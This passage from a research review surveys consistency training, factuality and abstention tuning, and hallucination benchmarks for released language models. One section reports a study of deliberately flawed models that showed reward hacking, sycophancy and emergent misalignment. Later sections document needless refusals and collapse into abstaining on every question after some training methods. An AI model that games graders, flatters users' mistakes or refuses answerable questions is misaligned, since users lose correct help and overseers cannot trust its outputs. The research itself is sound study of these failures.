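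However, the format stayed the same throughout. The prompt supplied the relevant facts, so the models needed to learn to check a list rather than to recall facts consistently. Ghosh and colleagues also tested negation by replacing the last part of a fact, for example changing Vietnam's capital from Hanoi to the Iranian village of Sorkh Qaleh, rather than by adding the word "not". A model could do well on this test and still accept both a statement and the same statement with "not" added.

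Raj and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA and tested on three other sets of questions. Training all the weights improved consistency on all three. With LoRA, consistency became slightly worse for Llama 2 and slightly better for Llama 3. But training all the weights did more damage to other abilities. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell noticeably, and they write that doing so on their larger dataset made the model unusable for several other tasks. They recommend LoRA for practical use, even though its gains hardly carried over to the other questions.

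In Yu and colleagues' trial, the gain extended from SimpleQuestions to PopQA, another set of short factual questions. It also appeared with paraphrases written by three other models, so Qwen3 had not just adapted to the style of one paraphrasing model. With paraphrases from one of the three, the share of SimpleQuestions items answered correctly in every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%. Choi tested only held-out questions from the same benchmark, with paraphrases by the same two models, so his results can't show whether the model learned a general rule or only the format of its training questions.

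None of the three trials on paraphrases tested whether the models also became more consistent on negated or reversed questions. Calanzone and colleagues trained on some logical constraints, tested on others, and report gains in several settings. Pres and colleagues suggest that training on many kinds of relation could teach a general habit of consistency, much as instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions in formats they have not seen, but they give no experiment to support this.

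### Objections to the objective

A model can satisfy a consistency rule without becoming more useful, for example by giving vague answers, abstaining, or repeating one answer whatever the question. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose two safeguards: training for consistency and helpfulness at the same time, or adding consistency training at the end while penalizing large departures from the original model. The first safeguard works best where the training data contain right answers. Where they do not, the penalty may limit how far the model moves towards an empty or wrong answer, but it does not identify the correct one.

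Another objection is that someone must specify which questions are related and how their answers should relate. Pres and colleagues reply that language models can do the checking, because checking two answers for consistency is much easier than writing correct ones. This is plausible for clear paraphrases, but models often reject their own answers, and their errors as judges would become part of the training signal. Some pairs are also harder to judge than they look. For example, Raj and colleagues used a set of ambiguous questions that includes when *The Simpsons* first aired as a short on another show (April 1987) and when it first aired as a half-hour programme (December 1989). A judge that mistook these questions for paraphrases would train the model to get one of them wrong.

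Consistency could also make a model too rigid, since a good answer sometimes depends on context. Pres and colleagues regard it as an open question when consistency training makes models more reliable and when it makes them inflexible. Performance on mathematics fell in two of the trials, though this does not establish that rigidity was the cause. Pres and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy may be acceptable in high-stakes uses if the model becomes easier to predict and audit.

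They also concede that larger general-purpose models have often overtaken neural networks with hand-built structure. They expect consistency training to fare better because it constrains a model's outputs without changing its architecture. Choi's results partly support the sceptics. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B still varied by 16 points between wordings of general knowledge questions, while the 70-billion-parameter version varied by only 11 without that training.

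### When agreement entrenches a flaw

The objective rewards a model for behaving the same way across related prompts, whether or not the behaviour is good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what this does to harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to create 108 deliberately flawed models, and then applied seven methods of consistency training. The models had one of four flaws:

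- **Reward hacking:** exploiting weaknesses in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that works only for the known test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** broadly harmful behaviour that arises from training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** relying on an irrelevant cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance.
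- **Sycophancy:** agreeing with a user's mistake, for example confirming that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

The table shows how often training reduced each flaw across all seven methods. The last column gives the average change in the rate of flawed behaviour for one method, bias-augmented consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue.

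| Flaw | Runs | Share of runs in which the flaw decreased | Average change with bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% | +10.0 points |

The seven methods differ in what they make consistent. Only three compare a model's responses to different versions of a prompt, and one of those compares internal activations instead of answers. The other four train the model on its own answers after it has selected, scored or revised them. The overall percentages are therefore better evidence about training a model on its own behaviour in general than about agreement between related questions. The increase in sycophancy with bias-augmented training was not statistically significant.

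Africa and Mani suggest that training strengthens a flaw that is stable across prompts and weakens one that is not. A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model shows a flaw with probability p on one prompt and q on a related one, and otherwise behaves well in a single way. The chance that its two responses agree is

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If a model shows a flaw 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% of the time on another, its behaviour on the two prompts agrees 58% of the time, and raising either probability increases agreement. Training for agreement alone would therefore push the model towards showing the flaw every time. If the probabilities are 60% and 10%, agreement is 42%. Lowering the first by one point adds 0.8 points of agreement, while raising the second by one point adds only 0.2, so training mostly removes the flaw. In both cases, training favours the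 behaviour that is more common across the two prompts.

The sycophantic models fit the first case. Africa and Mani observed that their responses followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. To measure this, they compared the training answers that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models with each other rather than one model's behavior across related prompts.

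As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned flawed models on their own most likely answers, without selecting or comparing any. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points on average and emergent misalignment by 0.8, and each flaw decreased in at least 70% of runs. Much of the improvement from fine-tuning for consistency may therefore come from retraining on the model's own answers, not from agreement. Sycophancy barely changed in the control, falling by 0.7 points. It rose by 4.2 points when the answer with the highest probability was selected, and by 7.8 when the model revised its answers. Selection and revision thus seem to contribute to the increase in sycophancy, though Africa and Mani do not claim a complete causal explanation.

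The effect of consistency training also depends on the model being trained. Earlier researchers had used bias-augmented training to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani say their results differed because an ordinary model usually answers well when the prompt has no misleading cue, so training teaches it to give the same good answer when the cue is present, whereas their own models were often sycophantic even without the cue. In Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions (−0.2). Developers who apply it to a finished chat model may therefore see little increase in sycophancy, although results from deliberately flawed models may not apply to flaws that arise naturally.

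## Fine-tuning for truth and for admitting ignorance

Consistency tuning can make a model settle on one answer without making that answer true. Factuality tuning aims to reduce false statements, which it can do by making the model get more answers right or answer less often.

### Two ways to make fewer false statements

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. Two kinds of training could each halve its errors:

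| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| After learning to get more right | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| After learning to abstain more | 35 | 25 | 40 |

The second row is better than the first in every respect, but the third has fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. If no other answers changed, 25 of the 30 new abstentions replaced wrong answers and 5 were needless refusals that replaced right ones. Accuracy on attempted questions rises from 44% to 58%, while accuracy on all questions falls from 40% to 35%. The trade is worth making if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

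The same choice arises within a longer text, where a model can leave out claims instead of refusing to answer. Cutting a biography from 10 true and 10 false claims to 5 true and 1 false raises its accuracy from 50% to 83% but halves the number of true claims. *Factuality tuning* studies of long answers therefore need to report the number of true claims as well as the percentage of claims that are true. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) measures both, and trains a model to write at the level of factual accuracy the user requests.

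### Preference training on checked text

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained models without human labels. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, and a smaller model checked every claim against the person's Wikipedia article. Each biography's score was the share of its claims that the article supported. The ten biographies of each person formed 45 pairs, and the higher-scoring biography in each pair was the preferred response.

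They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For each pair it calculates

lead = log(p₁ / s₁) − log(p₂ / s₂)

loss = −log[1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead))]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, s₁ and s₂ are their probabilities before this training, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. At the start, the lead is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred biography and halves the probability of the rejected one, the lead is log 4, and with β at 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

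Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, the model answered it 20 times, and the share of matching answers became the claim's score. This method rewards claims on which the model agrees with itself, so it cannot penalize an error that the model makes every time. The table shows both versions for Llama 2, tested on people and medical conditions that were absent from the training data:

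| Test | Training | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| Biographies | Wikipedia score | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Biographies | Agreement score | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |
| Medical questions | Supervised fine-tuning only | 11.8 | 6.8 | 64% |
| Medical questions | Wikipedia score | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Medical questions | Agreement score | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70% |

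Training on the Wikipedia score added true claims and removed false ones, while training on the agreement score mostly removed false claims, along with a few true ones. Human fact-checkers confirmed that training on the Wikipedia score improved Llama 1, but on medical questions they measured a gain of 18 percentage points, compared with 27 in the automatic check.

These models learned only one kind of task. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how to make a general assistant more factual. They first compared two sources of training text, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the same kind of automatic check. One source was the model itself, and the other was the same model with access to retrieved documents, which made its biographies much more accurate.

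| Model | Share of claims true |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.1% |
| Pretrained model with retrieved documents | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the biographies written with documents | 35.7% |
| DPO, preferring its own better biographies to its own worse ones | 41.6% |
| DPO, preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% |

Training on more accurate text made the model less accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest that this happened because the retrieved documents contained facts that were new to the model. This is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on such facts does harm.

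*FLAME* compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, into a general assistant. The ordinary method, training on human answers followed by DPO for helpfulness, made the model's biographies longer but less accurate. The pretrained model, with five sample biographies in its prompt, produced 15.3 true claims and 13.5 false ones per biography, while the ordinary assistant produced 24.6 and 35.0. The second method used the model's own text as the example answers for factual requests and added preference pairs based on factual accuracy. The resulting assistant produced 25.9 true claims and 28.5 false ones, and an automatic judge found it about as helpful as the ordinary version. Its biographies were 47.9% accurate, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary version and 53.1% for the pretrained model, so the second method undid only part of the loss in accuracy, though its assistant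 also gave far more correct information than the pretrained model.

### Reinforcement learning with a factuality reward

DPO learns from a fixed set of responses. In more recent work, researchers score new responses throughout training, which gives the model more opportunity to exploit flaws in the score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before writing long answers, using this reward:

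reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a language model classifies as supported by web search results. The first term is close to the share of claims that are true, and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if another language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight given to detail, and μ the weight given to quality. A response in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

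The model writes four responses to each request. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the four from each one, then makes responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable. An invented example with λ at 0.01 and μ at 0.1 shows how the terms interact:

| Response | True claims | All claims | Preferred to the original model's answer? | Reward | Difference from average |
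|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 20 | Yes | 0.84 | +0.08 |
| B | 15 | 20 | No | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| C | 9 | 10 | No | 0.84 | +0.08 |
| D | 15 | 30 | Yes | 0.61 | −0.15 |

A and B have the same numbers of true and false claims, but training favours A because it answers the request better. C has fewer errors but is less detailed and less helpful, and it earns the same reward as A. D is as helpful as A, but its 15 false claims make it the worst of the four.

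Chen and colleagues trained models with different terms switched on and tested them on six sets of requests for long factual answers:

| Terms in the reward | True claims | False claims | Share true | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | |
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
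| All three (λ = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |

The second and third versions had the highest accuracy but gave less useful answers, because they added true statements that had little to do with the request. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration lawyer and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The quality term largely prevented this, so the researchers chose the version with the accuracy and quality terms as their main model. Its answers contained half as many false claims and more true ones, so it did not become more accurate just by omitting information.

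Nobody checked these answers by hand, because doing so for long texts costs too much. Chen and colleagues used one model to check answers in training and another in evaluation, which makes it less likely that their model merely learned the quirks of one checker. But both checkers use the same general method, so they could miss the same errors. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar mix of terms, but checks answers against a list of facts prepared before training.

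### Teaching a model to abstain

When a model has no relevant knowledge, training it to be accurate can only teach it to guess or to abstain. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the fine-tuning examples about unfamiliar facts determine whether it guesses or abstains. The model can't work out the answers to these examples from what it knows, so it lowers its training loss by learning which answers are common among them. It then gives the same kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

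They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. After training, the model still favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but its predictions came closer to 50% B and 50% C as the questions became less familiar.

A second test used trivia questions and three versions of the training data:

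- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question, it abstained more and more instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed without regard to familiarity, it abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The number of abstentions in the training data therefore matters less than whether they fall on questions that the model can't answer.

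Rewards had the same effect. Kang and colleagues compared two schemes that both gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. Under the second scheme, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%, as in the threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests.

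A learned grader can be wrong about unfamiliar facts too. Kang and colleagues found that graders trained on data in which every answer about an unfamiliar fact was correct rated such answers highly in tests. They also found that overrating answers harms later training more than underrating them, and they recommend graders that err on the low side.

### Three-way rewards and their cost

R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a form of supervised fine-tuning in which "I don't know" replaces the training answers to questions the model cannot answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own version of R-Tuning with reinforcement learning. For their version, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and treated the question as unknown if none was right.

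Their own method gives a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Suppose the model responds to a question twice, abstaining once and answering wrongly once. If the reward only separates right answers from everything else, both responses get −1, which is also the average, so the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely. If the model instead abstains once and answers correctly once, the average is 0.5, and training makes the abstention less likely.

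The researchers trained on questions from one dataset, CRAG, and tested on CRAG and three others. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, answering without retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
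| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The three-way reward cut errors by more than half and lowered the share of right answers by only 1.1 points. R-Tuning led the model to abstain almost as often but lowered the share of right answers by 12.2 points, and the answers the model did give were no more reliable than before any training. For Qwen 2.5 7B, R-Tuning raised accuracy on attempted questions from 27% to 46%, but the model attempted only a fifth of all questions. The three-way reward lowered Qwen's share of right answers by 4.1 points.

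These net losses may understate the needless refusals, since training can also teach a model to answer some questions it previously got wrong. Llama's score with the right-or-wrong reward roughly indicates what it could have achieved if it had always answered. Its score with the three-way reward was nearly 6 points lower.

When the prompt included retrieved documents, the three-way reward cut Llama's errors on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining in this setting. If abstaining earns r points, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, which gives the thresholds in the table.

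| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 lowered errors by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again lowered errors by another 3.6 points but reduced right answers by 6.1 points.

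Needless refusals were most extreme on school mathematics problems, a task outside the training data. Llama solved 83.0% of them before fine-tuning. After R-Tuning it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%, so at least 74% of the problems were ones it had previously solved but now refused. When trained with the three-way reward instead, it solved 84.6% and refused 2.7%. Supervised fine-tuning without any "I don't know" answers also reduced the share solved, to 16.3%, so the abstention labels are probably not the only reason for R-Tuning's failure.

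*KARL* (2026) reports that a three-way reward with fixed values of 1, 0 and −1 can also fail, because models can collapse into abstaining on everything. If every sampled response to a question is an abstention, all earn the same reward and none is above average. Training then stops changing the model, even on questions it could learn to answer. Wei and colleagues' models kept answering many questions, so collapse is not inevitable.

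### Confidence under right-or-wrong rewards

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which gives a model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the prompts. They then asked the model to state its confidence in each answer.

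They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. The table shows this error in percentage points, on HotpotQA and on six other datasets of trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. The last row shows results for their own method.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA gap | Accuracy elsewhere | Gap elsewhere |
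|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward for accuracy and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The right-or-wrong reward narrowed the calibration gap on HotpotQA and widened it elsewhere, and both results would be expected if the model always claimed to be 100% certain. Such a model would have a gap of 37 points at 63.0% accuracy and 46 points at 53.9%, exactly as in the table. The trained model's stated confidence also did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gap narrowed on HotpotQA because accuracy rose, not because the model had learned to recognize its errors.

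The same kind of reward can also eliminate abstention. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Llama's abstention rate fell from 14.8% to zero, and it got nearly all of the hardest questions wrong. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of those questions. Damani and colleagues cite similar results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining.

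Chen and colleagues found more false claims in the long answers of two released reasoning models than in those of comparable models without reasoning training. The share of true claims was 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for QwQ 32B, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. They suspect that the training concentrated on mathematics and programming and neglected factual accuracy. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the reward caused the difference.

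The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose is to score the stated confidence as well as the answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge predictions. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. When the model states its true chance, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

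Both properties hold only for some scoring rules. Suppose the confidence term were the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. If the model gave an answer with a 60% chance of being right and reported 60% confidence, it would score −0.07 on average. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty is never more than one point.

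The new reward reduced the gap to 3 points on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Prompting the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty narrowed its gap only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the new reward had a gap of 9 points even without that analysis.

When a model's output includes a confidence score, developers can also choose after training how high the score must be for the model to answer, instead of fixing that threshold in the reward. The threshold is only as reliable as the scores, which were still off by 21 points outside HotpotQA.

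### Performance outside the training domain

Abstention learned with the three-way reward transferred well to other factual questions. These are Llama's results without retrieved documents, after training only on CRAG:

| Test | Wrong before | Wrong after | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 44.5% | 16.3% | 40.1% | 38.7% |
| Natural Questions (single facts) | 49.2% | 30.9% | 43.9% | 43.8% |
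| HotpotQA (several facts) | 53.9% | 18.9% | 34.0% | 33.2% |
| MuSiQue (several steps) | 64.7% | 16.0% | 10.5% | 8.2% |

Preference training on biographies seems to transfer less well. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with several preference methods. Nearly all the methods improved biographies, but nearly all performed poorly on open-ended questions from other fields, questions with false premises, and short questions about particular entities. Chen and colleagues report gains on all six of their tests, including biographies, after training on 7,000 varied factual requests. The variety may have helped, although their model, reward and algorithm also differed.

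Calibration training can also make a model less accurate. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics, its calibration gap on other subjects fell from 25 to 18 points, but its accuracy on those subjects also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%. They think the drop in accuracy may be due to forgetting.

### Effects on contradictions

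A model that gave only true answers would never contradict itself, but a partial improvement in accuracy can create contradictions. Suppose a user asks a model which network first aired *Seinfeld*, using two different wordings, and the model wrongly answers ABC both times. If training corrects only one of the answers, accuracy rises from zero to 50% and consistency falls from 100% to zero. The rewards described here would not penalize this conflict, because they lack the consistency term that Pres and colleagues propose.

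The main results of the factuality and abstention trials don't report how consistently models answered reworded, negated or reversed questions, so they don't show whether contradictions became rarer. Damani and colleagues come closest to measuring contradictions. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's average stated confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. A model that is 80% confident in one date and 70% confident in another contradicts itself, even if it never asserts both at once. With the calibration reward, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets they exceeded 100%, but by much less than with the right-or-wrong reward.

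## What measurements of released systems show

OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of about 1% for its GPT-5 models on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and reports a rate of 91.1% for GPT-5 on its own questions about research. Both tests count errors per claim, so the gap comes from harder questions and a stricter definition of an error. Other tests count errors per question or per answer, which changes the rate even for the same output.

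### Three rates from one set of answers

Developers report test results in system cards, documents they publish about a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 includes the SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. The two models were about equally accurate, at 24% and 22%, but gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often. Kalai and colleagues divide the wrong answers by all questions, but testers also use two other denominators:

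| Wrong answers divided by | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Questions the model attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 99% | 33% |

On these questions, o4-mini gives a false answer 75% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 26% of the time. However, 54% of the answers that gpt-5-thinking-mini does give are false. The last row shows how often a model answers falsely when it does not give the right answer.

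This last rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate doubles to 20/30, or 67%.

### Current results on factual questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses this rate in its AA-Omniscience test. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, and the test now has 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer each question once, without tools such as web search.

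The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with figures calculated from them:

| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
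| Gemini 4 Argon, high | at most 49% | 2–4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1's published accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions incorrectly. It failed to give the right answer to 32% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy and error rate can be calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. Argon is not among the three models with the highest net scores, so its net score is at most 46, the third-highest score, which limits its accuracy to about 49%.

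Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model tested, but its hallucination rate is high because it seldom abstains. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but it answers at most half of the questions correctly. Carbon ranks above both on the net score because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. Users who are harmed more by a wrong answer than they are helped by a right one might prefer Argon.

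Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Carbon, which he described as unreleased, "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Artificial Analysis' own figures are 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, so Voss may have confused the two models. He wrote that 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of the questions right, which would fit Argon. "Of the time" also suggests a share of all questions, but Artificial Analysis calculates its rate only over questions that the model did not get right. If the figure is Argon's, the model answers about 2% of all questions wrongly.

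A model can have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the 6,000-question version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Kalai and colleagues explain why a small model may recognize its limits more easily. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows some has to judge which questions it can answer.

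Conversely, an accurate model can have a very high hallucination rate. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, although the model was very accurate. If a model got 55% of the questions right, a rate of 91% would mean that it gave wrong answers to 91% of the remaining 45%, or 41% of all questions.

Released models have improved on this test. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version. The most accurate model has often not had the lowest hallucination rate. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked xAI's Grok 4 first for accuracy and Anthropic's models first for low hallucination rates. In spring 2026, it ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 first for low hallucination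 rate, at 17%.

The results don't seem to come from models memorizing published questions. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Mistakes in the answer key could matter more as models' error rates fall. Fan and colleagues cite an estimated error rate of 3% for SimpleQA's answer key. If AA-Omniscience's answer key had the same error rate, its mistakes could account for up to 2 of Carbon's 5 percentage points of wrong answers.

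Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate another 5%, so the index does not reward every guess, a flaw that Kalai and colleagues criticized in mainstream tests. If a model gets half of the questions right and a quarter wrong, attempting one more question raises its expected score only if the chance of being right is above about two thirds.

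### Long answers with citations

HalluHard tests longer conversations, with three turns each. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two responses. Fan and colleagues based the scores on 500 of the opening questions to limit costs.

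The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. A program built on GPT-5-mini then looks for the source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

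This definition is stricter than OpenAI's, because a true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the result for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search as "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases", but some of those claims may be true. On about 120 claims, the checker agreed with human judges 97% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

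Programming answers seldom cite sources, so Fan and colleagues check them for invented packages, functions and installation commands. They count a whole response as a hallucination if it contains at least one. The table shows the rates for two models with and without web search:

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
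| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The averages mix rates per claim in three fields with a rate per response in programming. The difference can be large. If a response contains five claims and each has a 30% chance of being a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that the response contains at least one is

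1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Errors in the same response are probably related, which would lower this figure. Even so, Claude's similar rates with search for research (29.6%) and programming (29.0%) do not mean that its responses in the two fields were equally reliable.

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation continued, and 3–20% of incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own mistakes because each response takes the whole conversation as input. In programming, rates fell in later turns, perhaps because requests became narrower, for example from building a program to fixing one function.

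In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure and invented subjects. Models usually abstained when asked about invented artworks or papers, but were more likely to hallucinate about little-known real ones. This fits the evidence that models decline to answer when a name seems unfamiliar, since an obscure real name may seem familiar enough to prompt an answer. A test that uses only invented subjects could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

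### How much web search helps

Search works well for short questions whose answers are easy to find online. Fan and colleagues cite SimpleQA accuracies of 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. SimpleQA itself has an estimated error rate of 3%, so GPT-5 has little room to improve on this test.

On HalluHard, search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by just over a quarter. It helped less with the content of claims than with finding real sources. The table shows how often each check failed on the research questions:

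| | Reference wrong | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

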